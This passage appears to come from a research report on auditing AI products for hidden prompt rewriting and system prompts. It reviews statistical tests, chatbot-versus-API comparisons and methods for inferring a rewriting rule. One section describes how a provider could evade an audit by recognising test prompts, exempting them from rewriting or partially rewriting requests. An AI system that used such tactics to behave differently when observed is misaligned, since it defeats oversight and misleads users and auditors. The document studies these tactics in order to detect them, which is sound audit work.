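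Simpler statistics can work if the auditor collects enough text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features such as word count, long words and positive or negative sentiment, and compared each with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For word count, the test compares the share of texts in each sample that are shorter than a given length, and its statistic is the largest difference between those shares at any length. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count alone detected 97% of cases in which 3% of the texts had switched from one older OpenAI model to another, but none of the cases in which 2% had.

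Dima and colleagues also added a line to the system prompt of a Llama model that wrote imaginary book reviews, and collected 3,000 reviews with each version of the prompt. One version told the model to ignore the description that followed, which called it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever". Average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers could not see the change by reading individual reviews, but the test detected it easily.

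All these methods need changes before an auditor can use them to look for rewriting:

| Method | Original target | Outputs in the main design | Change for a rewriting audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Altered or swapped models | About 250 per arm | Compare meaning or chosen traits |
| Prompt Detective | Unauthorised use of a known system prompt | Several answers to each question | Add a reference arm without the suspected instruction |
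| Behavioural fingerprinting | Copied system prompts | 75 per arm | Look for differences and control false alarms |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Altered or swapped models | 100 from the product, 10,000 from a trusted copy | Use only where the same open model is available |
| Text features | Updated models | Thousands per arm | Choose features the suspected rule would affect |

To test for swapped models, an auditor keeps the prompt fixed and checks whether the model differs. When adapting this test to detect prompt rewriting, the most important change is to run the same version of the model in the reference arm as in the deployed system. Otherwise, a difference in outputs could come from the model rather than from a rewritten prompt.

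Auditing image rewriting also requires different prompts from those used by Gao and colleagues, who asked models to continue Wikipedia passages and output nothing else, which leaves little to rewrite. An auditor should include short requests that leave details open, such as "a nurse at work", and detailed ones that a well-designed rewriter ought to leave unchanged.

Developers of tests for swapped models often treat prompt changes as a nuisance. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) tests whether a model can still be identified after GPT-4o rewrites each prompt to improve the picture while keeping the prompt's meaning. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when honest providers used hidden system prompts, the MMD test wrongly flagged a model swap 67% of the time, and the rank-based test 53% of the time. An auditor looking for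 prompt rewriting would count many of these false positives as correct detections.

Wang and colleagues' own test uses the model's choice of tool when several would do, such as three different calendar programs. Hidden system prompts led to false findings of a swapped model only 7% of the time. If a product's text differs from the reference but its choice of tools does not, a changed prompt is a more likely explanation than a swapped model. But a system prompt that tells the model which tools to prefer would make this comparison unreliable.

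### What a significant result leaves open

A small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but it does not measure how large the difference is. With enough outputs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. If a trait appeared in 20% of reference pictures and 21% of deployed ones, a test with 100,000 pictures in each group would almost certainly produce a significant result, though few users would notice the difference. An auditor should therefore report the two percentages and a confidence interval as well as the p-value.

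In Dima and colleagues' experiment, another version of the added line called the model the "brightest and happiest". Average sentiment fell again, from 0.584 to 0.480, although the wording suggests a rise. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁵, but the drop was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The test provided overwhelming evidence of a change, but someone who saw only the reviews would probably have guessed the wrong instruction.

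MMD estimates how far apart two output distributions are, but a larger distance is not always more important. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of services on a set of programming tasks and found that distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some pairs were far apart but about equally inaccurate, because they failed in different ways. Similarly, a new greeting at the start of every answer could produce a large distance, while a hidden instruction that removed one sentence about a regulator might produce a tiny one. The auditor has to decide which differences matter before running the test.

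These tests also do not establish why a service's outputs changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists system prompts among many things that can alter outputs, along with further training, hardware and requests sent to the wrong server. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but the measurements alone could not show whether any involved a prompt. When the researchers asked the providers Lambda and Nebius AI about changes to their services, both replied that they could not share details.

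### Providers that recognise an audit

So far the auditor has assumed that the product treats test prompts like any others. A provider that wanted to pass an audit could detect the test prompts and leave them unchanged. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe this tactic for providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The provider compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends matches to the genuine model and sends the rest to the cheaper one.

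The tactic would be even easier for a provider that rewrites prompts. It only has to skip the rewriting to pass the audit, while a provider that has swapped models has to run the expensive model.

A provider can also rewrite a random share of requests. If A(y|x) is the distribution of outputs when the prompt has been rewritten, and q(x) is the share of requests with prompt x that the provider rewrites, then

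D(y|x) = (1 − q(x))M(y|x) + q(x)A(y|x)

Suppose rewriting every request would raise the share of pictures with some trait from 20% to 35%. If the provider rewrites only one request in five, the share rises to 23%, and the auditor needs about 2,943 pictures per arm instead of 138. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect with altered models. When 20% of the outputs came from a less precise version of a model, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. However, this tactic also limits the effect of the rewriting, because most requests go through unchanged.

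Providers have more trouble recognizing an audit when its queries look natural. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each one only once. An MMD audit that sends the same Wikipedia passage ten times is much easier to spot. A provider can't exempt natural-looking test prompts from rewriting without also exempting many ordinary users.

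This conflicts with the simplest design for an image audit, in which one account asks for "a nurse at work" 138 times. The auditor can instead write 138 different requests for people at work and send each once to both arms, from several accounts and over several days. The requests should include the mistakes and odd details that real users type. This design measures the average effect over many prompts but doesn't give precise results for any single one.

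A provider may still be able to evade the test when the auditor uses natural queries. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that fully understood it. Such a provider might exempt from rewriting only the requests whose answers would stand out in the test. It could also recognise the auditor's accounts or payment details.

An auditor who has only one way to reach the product cannot detect perfect evasion. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) gives a short proof for a platform that has to meet a fairness standard. The platform knows what the auditor will measure, so it can answer every audit query with a model that passes and use another for the public. Everything the auditor sees is then consistent with an honest platform, so the audit's result applies only to the interface the auditor used.

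To detect whether a provider treats the auditor differently from ordinary users, the auditor needs evidence from outside the audit, such as outputs that volunteers received in their own use. If volunteers' pictures differ from the auditor's for the same prompts, the provider may be doing this, although the volunteers' settings and saved memories could also explain the difference.

Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which model is running. In their trial with a small Llama model, the hardware reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once. To rule out rewriting, the proof would also have to cover the software that prepares the prompt, and providers would have to agree to install the hardware.

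## Comparing a product with its API, and separating rewriting from other causes

An API often lets developers send a prompt without the company's standing instructions, so auditors commonly compare a chatbot with its API. Several research teams did this in 2026, and most found differences larger than baseline noise. It is much harder to show that hidden prompts caused those differences, because a chatbot and its API may also run different models, use different tools or filter answers differently.

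### The Stanford audit

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven chatbot systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three versions of Claude and two settings of Gemini) and to the closest matching API model for each. The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard test sets, on subjects such as science, school mathematics, common sense and social bias. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

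The researchers' software opened a fresh chat for every question, waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds. It asked each question five times on each access surface, rotating between accounts with the same subscription. The researchers switched off memory and chat history, and for ChatGPT and Claude they also switched off web search and other tools. They could not switch off search in Gemini, so they added "Please do not use web search" to its prompts on both surfaces.

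On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than in the chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The APIs were also more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the APIs and 94.8% of the time in the chatbots.

The gaps varied widely. On WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a sentence, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. But GPT 5.3 Instant did significantly better in ChatGPT on two benchmarks. The average gap was largest on the sycophancy test, at 11.9 points, and was only about 2.4 points across the other eight benchmarks.

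### Adding circulated system prompts

The researchers tested whether hidden instructions explained the gap by adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The accuracy gap did not narrow in the same way. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each difference, was 6.5 points before the change and 6.4 after. A simple average of the 45 reported gaps instead gives 3.8 and 4.2, which also shows no overall improvement.

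Large shifts in both directions partly cancel out in these averages. The circulated prompts narrowed 28 of the 45 printed gaps and widened the other 17. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. On the sycophancy test, a higher score means less sycophancy.

| System and benchmark | API | API with circulated prompt | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
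| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

The first two rows are what an auditor would expect if hidden instructions caused the gap and the circulated text was roughly right. The last row shows results on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues. There, the circulated prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score by 25 points, but the same model did slightly better in ChatGPT than through the plain API, so whatever instructions ChatGPT was using did not have that effect.

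The experiment therefore shows that a system prompt can change scores enough to produce gaps of this size, but that these particular texts do not explain the gaps overall. The real hidden prompts still might, because the circulated versions may be incomplete, out of date, or from a different subscription plan, or may refer to tools that the API model lacked. A company may also add text only to certain requests, which a single copied prompt would not reproduce.

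The match in consistency is weaker evidence for hidden prompts than it looks. Any long added text might make a model's answers less stable, regardless of its content, and two arms can be equally inconsistent even if their answers differ. A third arm, with an unrelated prompt of the same length, would help show whether the content mattered.

### Gaps that change direction

Other comparisons suggest that an auditor could not reliably recognise a company's instructions by looking for a consistent effect, such as making every model more agreeable.

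In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each on the website and through the API. Another language model played a suggestible user and began with the same 14 opening messages in each setting, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and signs of mania. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants then scored the replies for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support.

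ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on the website, with an average harmful score of 12.70 per turn compared with 7.40. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API (1.95 compared with 2.26). The difference for ChatGPT-4o is fairly clear, but the difference for ChatGPT-5 is smaller than the standard error of either average, so it could easily be noise. ChatGPT-5 also had a higher helpful score through the API (5.05 compared with 3.22), but 14 conversations per condition are too few to be confident about that difference.

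*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found clearer reversals using 50 medical questions that patients had posted online, each asked three times per condition. With GPT-5.3, 76% of ChatGPT answers and 54% of API answers included a request for more information from the user. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 52% and 77%. ChatGPT's answers also had more headings and lists than the API's with GPT-5.3, and fewer with GPT-5.4.

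The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how many medical concepts two answers shared, excluding those already in the question. For GPT-5.3, the index averaged 0.653 for pairs of answers from the same source (ChatGPT or the API) and 0.615 for pairs with one answer from each. Most of the disagreement between ChatGPT and the API was therefore ordinary variation between repeated answers. An auditor who had asked each question only once could have attributed all of it to the app.

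Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from four chatbots and their APIs for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. Overall, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic on their websites than through their APIs, but DeepSeek was less so. In one test, the researchers described the same personal conflict from each side and checked whether the model told both parties that they were in the right. DeepSeek did this for 43.0% of conflicts on its website and 82.3% through its API.

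Wang and colleagues used conflicts from the same collection as Klem and Peters, and both teams tested GPT-5.3, but their results disagree. Klem and Peters found that the model sided with both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in ChatGPT than through the API. Wang and colleagues found that it did so 3.0 points less often in ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. The teams used different samples and test procedures, and OpenAI may have changed the product between their tests. An auditor should be cautious about treating any one gap as a fixed property of a model.

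Moderation also differs between a product's website and its API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested sensitive statements on Gemini and ChatGPT and found systematic differences between the two. According to Klem and Peters' summary, the websites moderated more strongly. A filter could produce this pattern without changing the prompt.

### Products that change during an audit

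A comparison can also go wrong because one arm changes over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from mid-August on the same 14 opening messages. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint (the address developers send requests to) produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

The August results came from an earlier run of SpiralBench, the benchmark the team adapted, so differences in method may have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's API results were similar in both months, so a change in the ChatGPT-5 endpoint is a more likely explanation. OpenAI describes that endpoint as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, which means the model behind it can change while the endpoint's name stays the same.

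Sometimes behavior changes in only the product or only the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how far chatbots endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In another round of tests, its API score was again about 75, but its web scores had fallen to zero or close to it. A change to the web product's model or instructions could explain this drop, but a change to a model shared with the API would not.

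Test material can change as well. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a project that repeatedly submits Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's models and records which pages they flag. The project saves a link to the exact version of each page, so readers can check whether the page had changed. It also switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a jump in flagging that month might reflect the new model.

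Because Anthropic's system prompt updates apply to its apps but not its API, an auditor could run the same questions on both every day and check whether only the app's answers change suddenly when an update appears. Such a change would be evidence against slow drift or a change to the shared model as the cause, but it would not rule out another app feature launched the same day.

### Rival causes

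*A different model version* is hard to rule out because companies rarely reveal exactly which model produced a chatbot's answer. Wang and colleagues had to match chatbots to APIs using public names and documentation, and a mismatch could plausibly produce a gap as large as the ones they found. When they compared GPT 5.3 Instant with GPT 5.4 Instant through the API alone, accuracy differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, close to the average gap of 5.0 points between GPT 5.4 Thinking's API and ChatGPT.

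*Routing* means sending some requests to a different model or server. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that this happened through the API. Routing could help explain why ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, but so could a hidden instruction.

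Wang and colleagues checked for routing by asking 200 questions about social bias from three accounts for each provider, and found no significant differences between accounts. This is some reassurance about their main results, but it provides little evidence about routing that affects only sensitive conversations.

An auditor should also send product and API requests from the same place. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 12 locations and found that moderation varied substantially by location. A researcher who uses the chatbot at home and runs the API script on a rented server abroad could mistake this variation for rewriting.

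*Decoding settings* control how randomly a model chooses each token. There is fairly good evidence that they don't explain the gaps between products and their APIs. Klem and Peters repeated their API tests for three models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's choices much less random, and the conclusion about statistical significance was the same in all 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also found that changing the temperature and a related setting had no significant effect on accuracy, but they tested only two benchmarks, neither of which was among those with the largest gaps.

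*Retrieval* can change whether a product or its API appears more accurate. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the API, with web search on and off. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, the API scored 88.5% and ChatGPT 85.9% without search. With search, the API fell to 80.6% and ChatGPT to 84.4%.

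Turning search on in both the product and the API does not make them equivalent either. Encarnación and colleagues pooled the web pages that the two cited in their answers to a question and found that both had cited only about 4% of them.

*Memory* varies from one user to another. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 volunteers ask their own chatbots to complete psychological questionnaires. The volunteers had used these chatbots, which had memory functions, for more than six months. If the answers differed from those given through an API, the cause could be information the apps had stored about their users.

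Memory and retrieval can be part of the prompt rewriting layer, but finding that a chatbot remembers a user's diet is very different from finding that the company tells it which products to recommend. An auditor looking for company instructions needs to control for memory and retrieval.

*Output filters* act after the model has written an answer. They can block it, replace it or make the model try again.

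Training can produce the same behaviour as an instruction. Pu and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI gives the models behind ChatGPT's health feature dedicated health training. If a company trains a behaviour into the model behind both the chatbot and the API, comparing the two will show no gap, even though users experience the behaviour. The comparison may also show no gap if the API rewrites prompts too, as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 3.

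### Why outputs alone cannot settle the cause

Suppose that people ask a chatbot to recommend a laptop. Through the API, the model recommends the company's own laptop 20% of the time. In the chatbot, it does so 50% of the time. These invented figures fit at least four explanations:

| What happens in the chatbot | Calculation | Share recommending the company's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A rewriter adds a strong instruction to half the prompts, which raises the rate for those prompts to 80% | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 50% |
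| A rewriter adds a mild instruction to every prompt, which raises the rate to 50% | 1 × 0.5 | 50% |
| There is no rewriting, but the chatbot runs a different model | 1 × 0.5 | 50% |
| There is no rewriting, but a filter rejects three-quarters of the answers that recommend other laptops, and the model tries again | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) | 50% |

In the last row, an answer passes the filter with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Half of the answers that pass recommend the company's laptop.

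The problem is not limited to one prompt. In the notation used earlier, the auditor observes only D. For any rewriter R and model M, there is always a second pair that fits equally well: a rewriter R′ that leaves every prompt unchanged, and a model M′ defined by

M′(y|x) = D(y|x)

This second pair reproduces the product's behaviour exactly for every prompt. With more prompts, an auditor can measure D more precisely but still can't tell the two pairs apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because the data do not determine which explanation is true.

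The API helps only if the auditor assumes the chatbot runs the same model with the same settings. That assumption rules out the third explanation but not the filter, and the auditor still can't tell a strong instruction on half the prompts from a mild instruction on all of them.

In practice, the second pair may be far-fetched. A model is unlikely to end up, by accident, behaving as if it had read hidden instructions only when a request mentions lawyers. A good audit can therefore still make rewriting much more plausible than the other explanations, but the auditor has to change something that should affect rewriting differently from the other causes.

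### Designs that narrow the cause

The table sets out five such designs. Those marked as proposals follow from the reasoning above and still need testing.

| Design | Rival causes it counts against | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts already in expanded form | A different model version, decoding settings, training or filters, if they affect short and long prompts alike | The product's model may handle short prompts differently | Proposal |
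| Tasks that depend on exact wording | Model version, decoding settings, memory and output filters | The rewriter may skip such tasks, and the model may not count a separate system prompt | Users tried it on DALL·E 2; a proposal for chatbots |
| Paraphrase sets | Model version, decoding settings and training, if they affect all wordings alike | The same words may trigger a router, a search or a filter | Proposal |
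| A documented switch | All of them, if the switch changes only the rewriting | The switch may change other things too | Jahani and colleagues tested a makeshift version |
| An open model with and without a candidate rewriter | All of them, within the experiment | The closed product may not use that rewriter | Park and colleagues tested this with system prompts |

The first design suits image generators, whose rewriters often lengthen short prompts. In the earlier skyline example, sunsets appeared in 58% of the product's pictures and 10% of the reference arm's. The auditor would now write a long prompt that describes the buildings, the water and the style but leaves the time of day open. Suppose that 13% of the product's pictures then show a sunset, compared with 12% in the reference arm. The gap has fallen from 48 points to 1:

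(58 − 10) − (13 − 12) = 47

A model that simply favoured sunsets should have kept much of its lead with the long prompt. A rewriter that leaves detailed prompts alone would explain why the lead disappeared. If the lead had remained, the auditor could not have ruled out rewriting, because some rewriters also change long prompts.

Tasks that depend on exact wording can reveal a change more directly. Baio's unfinished prompt, "a sign that spells", made DALL·E 2 draw the words that OpenAI had added. An auditor could ask a chatbot how many words the message contains. If the message has 12 words and the chatbot keeps answering 19, it may have received seven extra words.

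Language models also miscount, so the auditor should send the same message through the API, once unchanged and once with seven words added. Random mistakes would probably vary, whereas added text should shift the counts in a consistent direction. A correct count is less informative, since the model may not count a system prompt as part of the user's message.

The auditor can also paraphrase a request to test whether particular words matter. For example, WhatsApp's hidden instructions changed what its chatbot should say once a user mentioned lawyers. An auditor could compare messages about "my lawyer", "my solicitor" and "the person handling my case". If the product differed from the reference arm only on the first two, a general difference between models would be a poor explanation. A trigger for particular words would be more plausible, but it might control a filter instead of a rewriter.

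A rewriter that turned all three messages into the same standard text would have the opposite effect, making the product's answers to them more alike than the reference arm's. A model trained to ignore small differences in wording could do this too, so the result would suggest rewriting but not prove it.

A documented switch is the strongest of these designs for a closed product, because the auditor can leave everything else unchanged. The auditor should alternate between on and off during the same session so that drift doesn't affect one condition more than the other, and should also check the switch with an exact-wording task.

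Jahani and colleagues tried to prevent rewriting by asking GPT-4 to leave prompts alone, but this often failed. xAI's separate entry point for exact image prompts comes closer to isolating the effect of rewriting. However, it also skips the step in which the chat model chooses the picture's proportions, so rewriting might not explain every difference.

Researchers who run an open model on their own computer know which model is running and exactly what text it receives. They can add or remove an instruction, as Park and colleagues did, to see how the instruction affects that particular model.

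The auditor could use the open model to predict a pattern to look for in the closed product. For example, a candidate rewriter might make sunsets and smiling people more common in the open model's images but not affect boats or cars. If the closed product differs from its reference arm in the same way across twenty such details, the candidate becomes more credible. The evidence is still indirect, because the closed product's model may respond differently to the same words.

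### Where black-box access falls short

Even when combined carefully, these designs depend on the API running the same model as the product and on any switch doing only what its documentation describes. Only the provider can confirm either condition. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers who cannot intervene in particular parts of a system cannot tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new model, revised instructions or something else.

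The cause of a fault doesn't always matter. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is no better off if the fault lies in the model rather than in a hidden prompt. A study of what users experience should measure the combined effect of the whole product, as Wang and colleagues deliberately chose to do. The cause matters when somebody has to fix the fault, or when a company is accused of secretly changing what people wrote.

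Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to give researchers API access to the systems that consumers use. In their study, ChatGPT's health feature activated for only 42 of 50 questions, apparently because the other eight concerned somebody else's health, and the ordinary API could not reproduce the feature. An API that faithfully copied the consumer product would make large audits much easier. But researchers couldn't identify the cause of a gap from it alone, because it would copy the model, the instructions and the filters together.

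To identify the cause, an auditor would need the full text that the model received, r, and a way to send text to the same model with rewriting off. The auditor could then compare three sets of outputs: the product's response to the user's prompt, D(y|x); the model's response to the original prompt, M(y|x); and its response to the recorded text, M(y|r). If the third set matched the first but not the second, the added or altered words would be enough to explain the difference. The auditor would not need to see the model's weights or training data.

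## Working out what the rewriting rule is

Auditors who can see the text the model received can work out the rewriting rule by reading a few hundred examples, but few outsiders will get that access. Auditors without it must first detect a change and show that other causes are unlikely. They then have to infer from the outputs what triggers the rewriting, what it adds or removes, how often it happens and which users it affects.

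### Varying one part of the prompt at a time

Haak and Schaer mapped Google's autocomplete by feeding its suggestions back in as new queries. An image generator usually returns only a picture, so an auditor adapting their method has to write the follow-up prompts.

The auditor starts with a seed prompt for which the product and the reference arm already differ, and divides it into slots such as occupation, place, number of people and level of detail. The auditor then changes one slot at a time and sends each version to both arms. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of 300 pictures in which the main person smiles:

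| Prompt | Slot changed | Reference arm | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse at work | None (seed) | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| A baker at work | Occupation | 22% | 37% | 15 points |
| A kindergarten teacher at work | Occupation | 80% | 83% | 3 points |
| A nurse at work in Lima | Place | 21% | 35% | 14 points |
| Four nurses at work | Number of people | 24% | 25% | 1 point |
| A nurse at work, plus 40 words on the uniform, ward and light | Level of detail | 22% | 23% | 1 point |

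The gap almost disappears for four nurses and for the long prompt, so the auditor investigates both cases. "Two nurses at work" and "a nurse with a patient" both describe two people, but only the first has a plural noun, so comparing them helps show whether the number of people or the plural noun matters. For prompt length, the auditor adds five, ten and then twenty words to find where the gap closes.

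Comparing two gaps takes more data than measuring one. With 300 pictures in each cell, the fall from 15 points to 1 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so a fall from 15 to 9 could easily be noise.

The auditor should prune branches that can't produce useful evidence. For example, the prompt "A welder at work" may produce mostly masked faces, so counting smiles would be pointless. The auditor should choose what to prune using the reference arm alone, because someone who has already seen the gaps between arms can discard evidence against a favourite rule.

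With four slots and five options for each, changing one slot at a time takes 17 prompts, or 10,200 pictures across both arms. Testing every combination would take 625 prompts and 375,000 pictures. But the smaller design can miss rules that depend on two slots at once. If the rewriter acts only on short prompts about one person, an auditor who starts from a long prompt about four people could change either the length or the number of people and still not trigger it. If either "nurse" or "hospital" triggers it, replacing only "nurse" in "a nurse in a hospital" doesn't remove the gap. Starting from several different prompts helps with the first problem, and changing slots in pairs helps with the second.

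The same procedure works for a chatbot. The slots might be the topic and whether the user mentions a lawyer, and the trait might be whether the answer names a regulator.

### Letting a model propose the rule

Auditors can count only the traits they think of, such as smiles, but a language model can suggest others. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) describes a method in which a model receives 20 pictures from each of two groups and lists ten concepts that seem more common in the first. A ranking step then scores each concept. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the same approach with openly available models, ranking the proposals against the full sets of images. In a rewriting audit, the first group would come from the product and the second from the reference arm.

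Direct evidence shows that this approach can identify a hidden instruction in text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemini model with and without an added instruction to adopt a persona, testing 36 personas four times each. For each topic, one language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described the difference. A second model then used the description to judge which version had written answers to new prompts.

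In every run, at least one description identified the planted persona, even though the researchers left out the topic most closely related to it. Nearly all the descriptions passed the statistical test, but only about 65% of topics produced one that named the persona. The rest mostly described related but vaguer traits. A description can therefore help tell two systems apart without stating the instruction that made them differ.

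The choice of prompts also matters. When Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed the test on prompts about personality and values. On prompts about people and other named subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. An auditor who used only the first set might have concluded that nothing had changed.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) offers two measures for describing such a rule. Frequency is the share of new answer pairs in which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the rule identifies the right system. If an auditor checks 1,000 pairs, finds the behaviour in 100, and the rule is right in 80 of those, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 80%. A rule with 50% accuracy would be no better than guessing, however often the behaviour appeared.

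### Testing the rule on fresh prompts

A rule inferred from a set of prompts may fit only those prompts. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when language models search for patterns in other models' behaviour. Their five tasks included finding when an image generator favours cats of a certain colour and when it draws too many right-handed people. They retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

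The false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, was between about 0.4 and 1 for searches that relied on a language model's judgement. An auditor who published rules found this way could expect at least about two in five to be wrong.

Madras and colleagues reduced the rate by spending half the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them, with a standard of proof that rises with the number of patterns tried. They convert each p-value into an e-value, for which large numbers are evidence against chance. One conversion they allow is

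E = 1 / (2√p)

If the auditor tests K rules and wants a false discovery rate of at most α, the procedure accepts the k rules with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

k × E₍ₖ₎ / K ≥ 1/α

Here E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value. With 20 candidate rules and α = 0.1, a single rule needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass on its own. The rise in smiling nurses from 20% to 35%, with 300 pictures per arm, has a p-value of about 0.00004 and an e-value of about 80. This would be strong evidence if the auditor had tested only one rule, but it isn't enough if the auditor tried 19 others and none of them did as well.

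The auditor can collect more pictures and multiply the e-values from successive batches, which suits an audit that keeps returning to promising branches. A second batch with the same result would raise the combined e-value to about 6,400.

Applying the stricter standard to the language-model searches reduced true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. Part of the loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of rules in advance. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, adjusts to the number actually tested and found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target rate. They caution that a pattern may still depend on how the test prompts were written. The auditor's fresh prompts should therefore include some written by other people, about subjects not used in the search.

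### Estimating how often the rewriter acts

Suppose that the smile rule survives. The auditor now wants q, the share of requests to which the rewriter adds a word such as "smiling". The seed prompt produces smiles in 20% of reference pictures and 35% of the product's pictures. When the auditor asks the reference model for "a smiling nurse at work", 95% of the pictures show a smile. If the rewriter adds the word with probability q, then

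0.35 = (1 − q)(0.20) + q(0.95)

and so

q = (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.20

The estimate is that the rewriter adds the word to one request in five. If b is the reference share, d the product's share and s the share when the prompt names the trait, the standard error with n pictures per arm is approximately

SE(q) = √[d(1 − d)/n + (1 − q)² b(1 − b)/n] / (s − b)

With 300 pictures per arm, the standard error of the estimate of q is √(0.2275/300 + 0.64 × 0.16/300) / 0.75 ≈ 0.044. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.09, so q is between 11% and 29%. With 138 pictures per arm, which would usually be enough to detect the rise, the interval would be ±0.13. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 900 pictures per arm.

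This treats the 95% as known. Estimating it from another 300 pictures would barely widen the interval. A much larger danger is that one of the assumptions behind the equation is wrong:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The reference arm receives unchanged prompts | The API adds the word too, and the true reference share is 10% | q is 0.29 |
| The added word is as strong as when the auditor types it | It is buried in a long revised prompt and produces smiles only 60% of the time | q is 0.38 |
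| Nothing else the rewriter does affects smiling | It gives every picture a warm style, which alone raises smiles to 30% | q is 0.08 |
| Scoring errors are equally common in all conditions | The scorer misses one smile in ten, but only in the product's pictures | q is 0.25 |
| All prompts have the same chance of rewriting | The rewriter always acts on one prompt in five and never on the others | The average is right but the rule is wrong |
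| The pictures are independent | The product reuses earlier results | The interval is too narrow |

The second assumption matters most. The added text can produce smiles at most 100% of the time, so if the other assumptions hold, q is at least 0.15/0.80, or about 19%, before allowing for sampling error. But if the text produces smiles only 35% of the time, q is 100%. As in the laptop example, an auditor can't distinguish these cases from the counts alone.

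The fifth assumption is easier to check. The auditor can write 30 different prompts and generate ten pictures from each. If the rewriter acts every time on one prompt in five and never on the others, about six prompts should produce nine or ten smiles, and the rest about two. If it acts on a random fifth of requests, most prompts should produce three or four.

Estimating q also keeps the auditor from mistaking a small gap in the table of slots for evidence that the rewriter rarely acts. The kindergarten teacher's gap was only 3 points, but 80% of the reference pictures already showed a smile. If naming the trait again produces a smile in 95% of pictures, q is 0.03/0.15, or 0.20, the same as for the nurse. The interval around that estimate would be about ±0.37, so the auditor learns almost nothing about teachers from this branch and could have pruned it.

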